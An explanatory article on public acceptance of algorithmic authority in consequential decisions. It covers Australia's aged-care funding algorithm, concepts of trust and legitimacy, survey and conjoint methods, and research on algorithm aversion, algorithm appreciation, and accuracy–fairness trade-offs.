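# Public acceptance of algorithmic authority in consequential decisions

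## What it means to accept an algorithm's decision

Public acceptance of algorithmic authority is people's willingness to abide by decisions that computer systems make about them, or to live under institutions that decide in this way. Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computer system to make a decision about a person or a policy, or to supply the recommendation on which the decision rests. Governments, courts, banks and employers now use it in deciding who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or release on bail. The algorithm may be a fixed set of rules written by officials or a model that has learned patterns from past cases. It has authority when people treat its output as binding rather than advisory. Acceptance matters most for consequential decisions, which materially affect someone's liberty, income, health, opportunities or rights.

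Australia's home care programme is a clear case of a binding algorithm. An older person who wants government-funded help first sees a professional assessor, who records their physical, cognitive and social needs in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm, which ANAO's official audit *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes as rules-based, then assigns the person to one of eight funding levels, worth from 10,731 to 78,106 dollars a year. A result one level too low can cost a person between 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

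An assessor may think the algorithm's result is wrong but have no power to change it. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released its instructions for 1 November 2025 onwards under freedom-of-information law. They let assessors override the algorithm to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care, but not to move someone from, for example, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* reports a complaint from a family whose mother has a progressive neurological disease. The system assigned her a wait of ten to eleven months. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, called the department's implementation unreasonable. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he asked for a change in the law to let assessors override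 mistakes.

The British Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model with a more limited role. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the model picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, that may need a second look, and staff then decide whether anything changes. It therefore advises, whereas the Australian algorithm decides, though the distinction is not perfectly clear in either country. Being selected for a review is itself a burden, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews uncover a payment error. In Australia, officials called assessment delegates still formally issue each classification. The two kinds of system are easier to tell apart by who can change the result than by who formally issues it.

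### Acceptance, trust, reliance and compliance

Accepting an algorithm's decision means being willing to abide by it or to live under the system that makes it. Much of the research uses "acceptance" more narrowly. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, defines it as a behavioural willingness to use AI. That definition suits a doctor choosing diagnostic software, but it fits badly for the decision subject, the person the decision is about, who often never chose to use anything.

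Trust is an expectation that a system, or the institution behind it, will work properly and treat people properly when they cannot check for themselves. The word appears on average more than a hundred times per paper in the studies that Biały and colleagues collected, though only about a tenth of those papers focus on it. Its meanings range from a belief that the software is reliable to confidence in the hospital that runs it. Reliance is behaviour, such as a caseworker copying the software's recommendation into the file, whether she trusts it or is behind with her work. Compliance means doing what a decision requires for any reason, including fear of a penalty. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that the decision-maker has the right to decide.

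A person can submit to a decision without accepting it in any other sense. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, describes Robert Austin, who was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter shortly before Christmas 2022. He applied for food stamps, emergency cash and, for her, Medicaid, the public health insurance. They qualified, but the state's automated system turned them down, and when he called to ask why, he could not reach anyone able to explain. Austin went without the benefits because he had no other state to apply to. He had not agreed with the decision, but a count of refused claims would include him alongside a claimant who thought the refusal was fair.

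Some job applicants think it wrong for employers to let software judge candidates but apply anyway. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, found that 7.8% of 1,919 American job seekers doubted that such employers had the right to decide this way and still intended to apply. Such an applicant is willing to go through the system, so she accepts it in a limited sense, while denying that it is legitimate. How limited depends on her alternatives. If comparable employers read applications by hand, her choice shows that she wants this job more than she minds the software. If none do, she is closer to Austin's position, and her application is weak evidence of willingness.

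A challenge to a decision is just as hard to interpret. By April 2026, about 800 older Australians had asked for a review of their assessment. Some of them may believe that software should not decide anyone's care. Others may accept the system but think it got their own case wrong, much as people who appeal a court judgment usually accept the court's right to judge.

### Perceived and normative legitimacy

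Social scientists usually use "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy. Abiri (2026) follows this usage in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defining legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to some power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. He argues that good performance cannot replace that belief. Social media companies gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules. In his view, even a perfectly benevolent AI could meet the same resistance.

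Normative legitimacy is having the right to decide, whatever people believe. A public may revere a ruler who seized power by fraud, or despise a court that has every right to sit. Surveys measure the belief, but what confers the right is a question for political philosophy. The Australian Ombudsman's criticism illustrates the difference. He warned that the algorithm might undermine public confidence, and added that "a reasonable person would, in my view, lack confidence" in its fairness and consistency. The second claim is about what people have grounds to believe, so it would stand even if every pensioner were satisfied.

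Political scientists also divide legitimacy by the stage of the decision. Input legitimacy concerns who has a say, throughput legitimacy concerns how the authority makes the decision, and output legitimacy concerns how good the result is. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output in 1999, and Vivien Schmidt and others later added throughput. Starke and Lünich (2020) turned the three into survey questions in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*. They asked whether people like the respondent could influence the process (input); whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate (throughput); and whether it would achieve its stated goals and whether the respondent accepted the decision (output).

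The scheme helps to sort the Australian complaints. Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the assessment tool, felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm, a complaint partly about input. The Ombudsman objected mostly to throughput, citing poorly explained calculations, weak checks on assessors' qualifications and the lack of any human power to make corrections. His investigation did not measure whether the algorithm's results suit people's clinical needs, so the size of any output failure remains unknown.

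Throughput legitimacy overlaps with procedural justice, an older idea from social psychology. Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result, so a claimant can lose after a fair hearing. The psychologist Tom Tyler's research, on which Abiri draws, found that people are more willing to accept decisions, even adverse ones, when the authority gives reasons they can follow and shows neutrality and respect. In work from 1977 that Wang and colleagues cite, Robert Folger found that a chance to speak reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome. Psychologists offer two explanations. Fair procedures help to catch mistakes, and people also take them as a sign that the authority respects them. If only mistakes matter, people do not need a hearing when a program is accurate enough, but if they also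 want respect, they may object even to a program that never errs.

### How researchers measure acceptance

Most of the evidence is self-reported. Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed relied on surveys, and another 12.4% used survey experiments. More than a quarter of all the studies were about the United States.

An opinion poll of a representative sample can measure how common an attitude is and, if repeated, whether it is changing. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that about two-thirds of Americans would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Such a poll cannot identify what causes the attitude, and it does not reliably predict behavior. In an earlier survey of American, British and German executives, more than 90% of firms with recruitment software used it to filter or rank applicants, so many of the reluctant Americans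 presumably apply to such firms anyway.

Researchers test what causes people to accept a decision with vignette experiments, in which participants are randomly assigned different versions of a short text and then answer the same questions. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich surveyed 572 members of an online panel in German about the European Union's annual budget. Everyone saw the same chart of spending, and only the last paragraph of the text varied. It said that politicians set the budget, that an algorithm did, or that politicians passed a budget an algorithm had proposed. Respondents who read that the algorithm decided alone rated the process as less fair and the budget as less likely to achieve its goals (3.15 on a five-point scale, against 3.37 for the politicians). Because the versions were assigned at random, the difference can be attributed to the last paragraph.

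The design can't show which part of that paragraph caused the effect. One reader may take "algorithm" to mean that nobody can be held responsible, another that nobody voted for it, and a third that the machine will overlook something. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto raised this problem for classical survey experiments in general in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, and proposed conjoint experiments as a remedy. Each respondent sees two options, each a list of features, and chooses one. A computer sets the value of every feature at random, and the respondent repeats the task several times with new pairs. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can estimate how much each one affects the choice.

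The usual measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the change in the probability that people choose an option when one of its features switches from a baseline value to another, averaged over all respondents and all values of the other features in both options.

Suppose benefit offices differ in whether a human or an algorithm decides and in whether the decision takes a week or a month, which makes four possible offices. Ann, Ben and Cara care most about speed and, where speed is equal, prefer the algorithm. Dev and Eve care most about having a human, and then about speed. Each person compares each office with all four, including itself, and tosses a coin when the two are identical.

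| Respondents | Ranking, best to worst | Human-run offices chosen | Algorithm-run offices chosen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cara | algorithm/week, human/week, algorithm/month, human/month | 37.5% | 62.5% | −25 points |
| Dev, Eve | human/week, human/month, algorithm/week, algorithm/month | 75% | 25% | +50 points |
| Average of all five | | 52.5% | 47.5% | +5 points |

Ann's figure is 37.5%. The human office that takes a week beats both month-long offices, loses to the faster algorithm and ties with itself, which gives 2.5 wins out of 4. The human office that takes a month only ties with itself, which gives 0.5 out of 4. Together that is 3 out of 8.

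The AMCE of a human decision-maker is therefore plus 5 points, even though three of the five respondents would pick the algorithm whenever the two offices were equally fast. The average is positive because Dev and Eve care more about who decides. A human shifts their choices by 50 points, while the algorithm shifts the others' by 25. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed more generally that the AMCE can point the opposite way from the majority's preference, even when every respondent is perfectly rational. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, summarised their point by saying that the AMCE combines the direction of preferences with their intensity.

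An AMCE also depends on what other options are offered. The same calculation gives speed an AMCE of 40 points. If every office took a week, the AMCE of the human would fall to minus 10, even with the same five people and the same preferences. A conjoint result is a sound measure of how much a feature raises an option's chances within the range of options the researcher chose, and that range should be reported with it.

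Polls, vignettes and conjoint experiments share two further weaknesses. First, the choices are hypothetical and have no consequences for respondents. Political scientists have found that conjoint answers match real-world choices well, but this does not show that someone who rejects an algorithm on a screen would give up a month's income to avoid one. Second, respondents are often observers judging a decision about somebody else. Earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues found that decision subjects react differently from observers. Observers can weigh consistency across thousands of cases, while subjects have only their own case and usually know its outcome. Asking respondents to imagine themselves as the claimant reduces this difference but does not eliminate it.

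In a typical laboratory game, participants make forecasts, earn more when they are accurate, and choose whether to use their own judgement or an algorithm's. Overriding a better algorithm lowers their earnings, so their choices provide evidence that a questionnaire cannot. But these choices mainly show whether people rely on a tool when the stakes are small. They are a poor guide to whether a pensioner would accept a funding level set by a system she did not choose.

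Field experiments come closest to showing how people respond to real decisions about them. An agency or firm randomly varies something for its claimants or customers, such as who or what decides or what the letter explains, and researchers count how many appeal, withdraw or come back. These experiments are hard to arrange because few institutions will randomise who judges a claim to care or liberty, and a result from one office may not hold in another. Even a well-run experiment records only what people do, so researchers have to ask claimants who stop pursuing a case whether they were satisfied, exhausted or unaware that they could appeal.

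## Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well. Algorithm appreciation is a preference for the algorithm, or a tendency to give its advice more weight than a person's. Experimenters have found both, sometimes with the same materials, and much of the research since 2015 tries to explain when each occurs.

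For decades psychologists mostly assumed that the public resisted algorithms but did not test this. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human forecasts with simple formulas, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. Experts in those fields were sceptical. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of forecasts about health and behaviour and found that the formulas beat the human forecasters by 10% on average.

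### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, proposed that people turn against an algorithm because they see it make mistakes. In the first of their five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an MBA admissions officer. They saw the files of real past applicants, which included test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank in the class on a combined measure of grades, classmates' respect and later career. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same information.

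The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants, each followed by the true result. The second made their own 15 predictions and saw the true results. The third did both, and the fourth did neither. All participants then chose whether to base their bonus on their own predictions or the model's for ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentile points of the true result.

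People who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, although betting on it would have earned them more on average. The other experiments changed the task, the bonus or the human alternative. In the airline task, participants ranked American states by number of departing passengers.

| Participants | Task | Human alternative | Model's average error | Human's average error |
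|---|---|---|---|---|
| 361 | MBA students | Own predictions | 22.1 percentile points | 26.6 |
| 206 | MBA students | Own predictions | 22.6 percentile points | 28.6 |
| 410 | Airline passengers | Own predictions | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 |
| 1,036 | Airline passengers | Own predictions | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 |
| 354 | MBA students | Another participant's | 22.0 percentile points | 26.6 |

Across the five experiments, 741 people watched both the model and a human make predictions, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model do better. They were still among the least likely to choose it. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at people who had seen the model do better, the drop in choosing it was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that could test this. The exception was the smaller airline experiment (p = 0.11).

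Watching a human err did not lower people's confidence as much as watching a model err. In the first experiment, people who had seen neither forecaster perform rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, while those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own rated it at 2.63. Confidence in their own forecasts was nearly the same in the two groups, at 2.70 and 2.66, even though people made larger errors than the model.

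Part of this loss of confidence was justified. People with no experience guessed that the model would land within five points of the truth 47% of the time, but judging by the bonuses it earned, it did so only about 18% of the time. Those who had watched both forecasters guessed 37%, which was still too high. For their own predictions, the two groups guessed 37% and 32%, when the true figure was about 14%. Experience therefore lowered people's estimates of the model more than their estimates of themselves, even though the model was more accurate.

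The participants' other answers suggest why. They thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. On that view, a person may not repeat an error, while a model's error reveals a permanent flaw. Participants in every group also thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction, so the data did not support the rival explanation that people choose the human because only a human might get the answer exactly right.

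### Giving more weight to the same advice from an algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) measured how far people move towards advice. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and may then revise the estimate. The weight on advice is the size of the revision divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. If someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163 and settles on 152, they have moved 9 of the 20 pounds, so the weight on advice is 0.45.

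Participants received the same advice, labeled as coming either from an algorithm or from other people. In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, the average of 415 earlier guesses, and the man weighed 164. The researchers could truthfully use either label because an average is both a simple algorithm and a summary of human opinion. On average, people who were told the advice came from an algorithm moved their estimates 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who were told it came from other people. The gap was similar when participants forecast the chart positions of pop songs (37% against 21%) and when they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another (38% against 26%).

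The researchers described the matchmaking experiment to 119 academics, recruited largely through the mailing list of a society for research on judgement and decision-making, and offered a prize for accurately predicting the results. The academics expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but participants had given it 0.11 less.

The researchers also tested people who forecast for a living. They gave 301 online participants and 70 American national security professionals the same questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people. The professionals heavily discounted advice from either source, which made their forecasts less accurate than the online participants' when the advice came from an algorithm.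 A caseworker or a judge resembles these professionals more than the online participants.

People can prefer algorithmic advice to human advice and still underuse it. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice was one random person's estimate and the algorithm's was an average of 314 estimates. To be accurate, participants should have moved halfway towards the single person's estimate (a weight of 0.5) and all the way to the average (a weight of 1). They gave the algorithm more weight than the person (0.34 against 0.24), but they fell much further short of the ideal weight for the algorithm.

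### Why both results can hold

Logg and colleagues pointed out that their results agree with those of Dietvorst and colleagues where the two overlap. In Dietvorst's 2015 experiments, participants who had not yet seen the model perform either preferred it or split about evenly. Aversion appeared after participants received feedback on the model's performance, and Logg's experiments gave no feedback. Later papers nevertheless cited the 2015 article as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general.

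People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgement is the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, without any feedback, and randomly assigned 403 people to choose between the algorithm's estimate and either their own or another participant's. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant's estimate, but by only 66% when it was their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people trusted their own estimate more than a stranger's. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore ordinary overconfidence. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that participants were more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves.

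Judging advice is also different from following it. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* distinguishes bystanders, who rate content from a person or an AI, from decision-makers, who accept or reject a recommendation. It reports that people generally preferred human advice when making individual decisions.

People who claim benefits or home care usually have firm opinions about what they need, so they are more like the participants who compared the algorithm with themselves than those who compared it with a stranger. If a claimant thinks her result is wrong, she has seen only one output from the system and considers it an error.

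### What the combined studies find

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies by converting each result into a comparable effect size, commonly Cohen's d. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Here a negative d means people favoured the human. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of −0.50 means about 69% of ratings of the human exceed the average rating of the AI.

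Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people appreciate AI only when they see it as more capable than a human and see no need for the decision to take account of the individual. The average effect was 0.27 in favour of AI when both conditions held and 0.50 against it otherwise.

Participants in the 2015 experiments may have had the same concern. They thought a human was better than the model at treating each student individually, but they did not think so about American states.

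In one check, Qin and colleagues divided the decisions at the median on each dimension, which gives four average effects.

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

An algorithm's capability greatly affects whether people accept it when they want little besides a correct answer, but hardly matters when they want personal treatment. This pattern held after the removal of eight outliers. People probably want personal treatment in decisions about care, bail or a job, so more accurate software might do little by itself to win acceptance there. However, this is an inference from comparing different tasks, and no single experiment in the set varied both capability and the desire for personal treatment across all these decisions.

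Results also varied widely between studies. Even in the category most favourable to AI, a new study would have an estimated 80% chance of finding an effect between −0.26 and 0.66, a range that includes moderate aversion.

Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for software, and in what people said than in what they did. It was stronger when each participant saw only the human or only the AI, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use, which counts against the idea that people just need more exposure to technology. This is weak evidence about individuals, though, because countries differ in many other ways. The newest article in the set dates from 2022, so the results provide little evidence about attitudes to today's chatbots.

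Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found a smaller overall reluctance. They pooled 287 effect sizes covering more than 119,000 people and estimated an average of −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to −0.08). They argue that people judge AI partly as a tool, by its usefulness, and partly as an agent, by the standards they apply to someone acting on their behalf. They then estimated how much each feature of the AI, the task and the study changed acceptance, holding the others constant.

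- Acceptance was 0.475 higher when people saw the AI as more capable than a human.
- It was 0.335 lower when the AI acted on its own than when it only gave advice.
- It was 0.204 lower for tasks that involved moral judgement, and 0.228 lower for those that involved sensitive personal information.
- It was 0.360 higher when participants could earn extra money for performing well.
- It was 0.266 lower in what people did than in their stated attitudes.

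The distinction between advising and acting is close to the one between supporting a decision and having authority over it. If the effects are additive, as the statistical model assumes, an AI that acts alone on a moral and private matter would score about 0.77 lower than one that gives advice on a matter that is neither. That would be a large aversion, although the overall average is small.

Reluctance appears to be shrinking. Li and colleagues found that acceptance rose by 0.02 for each later year of publication. At that rate, an average deficit of 0.15 would disappear in seven or eight years. The estimate has a wide margin of error and uses publication dates, which can fall years after the fieldwork. The rise could also reflect changes in the AI that researchers described to participants, although the model adjusts for several of those features.

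### Surveys of whole populations

Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, used nationally representative samples in six countries, which represent the public better than laboratory volunteers or online workers do. Respondents chose whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred the human.

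Some respondents received brief information before they chose. Describing the human's expertise enlarged the majority for the human by three percentage points, while describing the data behind the algorithm reduced it by eleven. Giving both descriptions reduced it by eight points, the sum of the separate effects. The description of the algorithm may have had the larger effect because people already assume a human decision-maker is qualified but know much less about what an algorithm uses.

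Past experience mattered more. Among people who reported good experiences with algorithms and read about the data, the preference for the human reversed. The direction of causation is unclear, because people who like algorithms may use them more and remember the experience more favorably.

Two of the same researchers had earlier reported a different result. In *Do People Like Algorithms?*, Sunstein and Reisch (2023) described what they called highly preliminary findings. Without any information, people split about evenly between the human and the algorithm, and a short account of the algorithm's data caused a large shift towards the algorithm. The strong majority for humans in the later study is not evidence that attitudes hardened between the two studies, because the later study used representative samples in six countries, while the earlier one described its participants only as "our tested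 groups".

The type of decision also made a difference in Hungary. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment in which 2,100 people read randomly assigned versions of decisions about medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. Respondents trusted decisions involving a person more than automated ones in every area except investment. The gap was smaller among people who understood AI well, worried less about privacy or had a more open personality.

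The exception for investment fits the capability–personalization framework, since an investment's success has a clear measure and most people want a good return more than individual attention. It also agrees with Germann and Merkle (2023), who paid participants to choose between human and algorithmic fund managers and found that they cared mainly about returns. Hiring and diagnosis also have results, but a mistake in either affects a particular person, who may feel that their case is unusual.

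### When aversion is a mistake

The questions in the six-country survey did not establish that the algorithm performed as well as the human, so respondents who chose the human were not necessarily making an error or showing algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Even when an algorithm does perform as well, people may avoid it because they wrongly believe it is worse, or because they dislike it despite knowing it is as good.

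Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates these reasons in a mathematical model, adapted from research on gender discrimination. An evaluator judges a piece of work after learning whether a human or an algorithm produced it. She combines her prior belief about that type of worker with the evidence in the work itself. The gap between her valuations of identical work from the two sources is:

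aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

The weight w is the share of a person's judgement that comes from prior belief. It equals p ÷ (p + s), where p is the precision of their prior belief about quality and s is the precision of the evidence. Clearer evidence raises s and lowers w, so it reduces aversion that comes from beliefs but not aversion that comes from dislike.

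Suppose Mara thinks humans are two points better than algorithms but doesn't dislike algorithms, while Tom thinks the two are equally good but has a one-point dislike of using an algorithm.

| Evidence about the work | w | Mara's aversion | Tom's aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague (s equal to p) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clear (s nine times p) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Mara and Tom both prefer the human when the evidence is vague, and no survey question about those choices could tell them apart. Only Tom still prefers the human when the evidence is perfect.

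Antoniou tested the model in March 2025 with 349 people in Britain. Each evaluated five answers to economics questions and earned 50 pence for every answer they correctly marked as right or wrong. Some participants saw questions with a calculable answer, such as the chance that a random applicant will win a scholarship, while others saw questions that call for more judgement, such as whether a rent freeze will ease a housing shortage. Everyone who saw the same questions evaluated the same answers, but some read that economists had written them, some read that AI chatbots had, and some read nothing about the source.

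The outcome was the number of answers a participant marked correct minus the number marked incorrect, which could range from −5 to +5. On the judgement questions, the answers scored 0.26 higher with the economist label than with the chatbot label, and on the calculable questions they scored 0.12 lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Antoniou concluded that the sample showed no algorithm aversion, whether from beliefs about algorithms or from dislike of them.

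That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The study had only about a 52% chance of detecting the small-to-moderate effect that Antoniou considered, and the result on judgement questions is compatible with a human advantage of up to about 0.9. The comparison between question types is also doubtful. In the model, judgement questions are those with vaguer evidence, but participants evaluated about 1.2 more answers correctly on those questions than on the calculable ones. The experiment also measured how people rate somebody else's answers, whereas Antoniou suggests that aversion may be more relevant when people hand over a decision they could later regret.

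The distinction between beliefs and dislike is useful even though this experiment could not settle which matters more. The 2015 experiments point mostly to beliefs, because a loss of confidence in the model partly explained why people stopped choosing it. But most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human, which suggests some dislike of the model or attachment to human judgement as well. The results of the six-country survey are similarly mixed. Learning about the algorithm's data changed some minds, so beliefs played a part. Many people still preferred the human, but they may still have believed that the human was better, since they learned about data and not about accuracy.

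Avoiding an algorithm because of a false belief is a mistake by the person's own standards, since she wants a good result and chooses a worse way to get one, but avoiding it out of dislike may not be. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, describe algorithmic decision-making as an exchange in which people give up control over a decision to get a better outcome. A person may reasonably refuse this exchange if she values control, or if she thinks it undignified for a machine to judge her. In the first of the 2015 experiments, relying on oneself cost an average of 40 cents, which a participant who enjoyed making predictions may have thought worth paying. The value people place on control also fits a later finding by Dietvorst and colleagues, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts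 even slightly.

Enjoyment is a less convincing explanation for why some participants gave up about the same amount to rely on a stranger. It also doesn't justify choosing a less accurate judgement when someone else bears the consequences. A patient who prefers a less accurate doctor takes the risk herself, but an admissions officer who prefers her own judgement passes her errors on to the applicants. In the MBA experiments, human judges made 15% to 29% more error than the model.

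## Accuracy, errors and favourable outcomes

A common view is that people will accept whatever decides best, so aversion to algorithms mostly reflects a lack of information and a good record would overcome it. Many experiments cannot test this view because they tell participants little about how well the algorithm performs. Schaap and colleagues point out that some favour the human by giving unequal information about the two. Their own three experiments, with 841 people, varied how much benefit and control the human and the algorithm each offered in choices about money and romance. Participants showed little aversion to algorithms as such. They wanted both benefits and control, and weighed them differently in different settings.

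People can stop using an investment adviser or a dating service, so a stricter test of the view needs decisions they cannot avoid, such as a judge's ruling on a defendant.

### Choosing between deciders with known error rates

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed 9,030 American adults between May and July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Each respondent read about one kind of decision, either whether to jail defendants before trial or whether to grant bank loans. They compared ten pairs of hypothetical decision-makers, choosing one from each pair and rating both. Some respondents compared two humans, some two algorithms, and the rest a human with an algorithm.

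Three figures described each decider. In the bail version, the crime rate was the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after the decider mistakenly released them. The other two figures were the false positive rates for white and minority defendants, meaning the percentage of low-risk people in each group whom the decider wrongly kept in jail. The loan version used the default rate and the percentage of low-risk applicants wrongly refused. A computer drew every figure at random, from 10% to 50% for bail and from 0% to 10% for loans, so humans and algorithms performed equally well on average. Bansak and Paulson measured racial unfairness as the gap between the two false positive rates.

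The table shows how many percentage points a decider's chance of being chosen fell as each figure got worse. The 40-point and 10-point columns show the one-point effect multiplied by the widest difference respondents could see.

| Measure | Bail, 1 point worse | Bail, 40 points worse | Loans, 1 point worse | Loans, 10 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 1.1 | 44 | 4.3 | 43 |
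| Minority false positive rate | 0.8 | 32 | 3.6 | 36 |
| White false positive rate | 0.6 | 24 | 2.6 | 26 |
| Racial gap | 0.2 | 8 | 0.8 | 8 |

The preference for humans was small by comparison. Respondents choosing between a human and an algorithm picked the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for bail and 4.3 for loans. Bansak and Paulson estimate that a majority would choose the algorithm if the crime rate under it were eight points lower than under the human.

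That average combines people with opposite preferences. After making their choices, respondents said which kind of decider they thought did better in the real world. In the bail version, about 40% thought judges were both fairer and better at keeping crime low, and they chose the human 63% of the time. About 33% thought the same of algorithms, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. For loans, 38% thought algorithms did better on both counts and 30% thought humans did. Both groups saw figures drawn from the same ranges, so something other than the figures influenced their choices. They may have doubted the figures, or answered the later question in a way that justified their earlier choices. Both parties favoured the human in the bail version, Republicans by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5.

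### Professed and revealed concern for racial fairness

Respondents gave racial equality more importance when asked about it directly than when choosing. In the bail version, 26% ranked equal false positive rates as the most important goal, while 20% ranked low false positive rates first. In their choices, however, removing a 20-point racial gap mattered only about as much as cutting both groups' false positive rates by three points. Bansak and Paulson suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may give the answer they think others expect.

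Respondents' choices may also understate their concern about racial injustice. The table of figures did not show the racial gap, so respondents had to calculate it by subtraction. Those who took longer over the survey or had a college degree gave the gap no more weight, which counts against this explanation, though neither directly measures whether someone calculated the gap. Respondents also objected more to wrongly jailing minority defendants than white ones, which is itself a form of concern about racial injustice. This difference in objections was especially large among Democrats and nonwhite respondents, and disappeared among Republicans.

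Bansak and Paulson found no sign that people hold algorithms to a stricter standard of racial fairness than human deciders, despite the publicity about biased software. The racial gap had about the same small effect on choices whether the decider was a human or an algorithm.

*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) compared support for two kinds of algorithm. One ignores characteristics such as race and sex, which makes it more accurate but can produce unequal results. The other reduces the inequality but is less accurate. Support for the more equal algorithm fell sharply as it lost more accuracy, but people gave equality more priority when the alternative produced large disparities. Democrats favoured equal results over accuracy, and Republicans the reverse. People who agree that decisions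 should be accurate can therefore still disagree about which algorithm is better.

### Choosing an algorithm, then rating its decisions

Bansak and Paulson's respondents judged as observers. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) studied people who were subject to the decisions and had their own money at stake. Chugunova and Luhan had presented the project at conferences in 2019 and 2021, so most participants probably took part before ChatGPT existed.

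The participants, nearly all of them students, earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting exercise and a reasoning puzzle, which represented luck, effort and talent. They then formed pairs, and each chose whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, the choice was made at random. The person was an uninvolved participant who was paid a flat fee and told to decide fairly. The algorithm imitated the choices that 506 people in Britain and Germany had made in an earlier survey. For example, 76% of them left unequal earnings from effort unchanged in one situation, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76%.

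In Chugunova and Luhan's study, participants chose the algorithm over the human in about 64% of 1,152 choices. The decision was a moral one with no correct answer, and earlier research had led the researchers to expect a preference for the human in such cases. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose the human.

Participants later saw each decision, learned who had made it and rated it on seven-point scales. After adjustment for how the tokens were divided, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than algorithmic ones for fairness and satisfaction. Getting the decider they had chosen made no difference. When Chugunova and Luhan added participants who had no choice of decider and used a different statistical model, the human advantage in fairness fell to 0.12 points and was no longer statistically significant.

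The outcome of the decision mattered much more than who made it. Participants who lost tokens overall rated the decision 0.90 points less fair and were 0.52 points less satisfied. Gaining tokens increased satisfaction but had no clear effect on perceived fairness.

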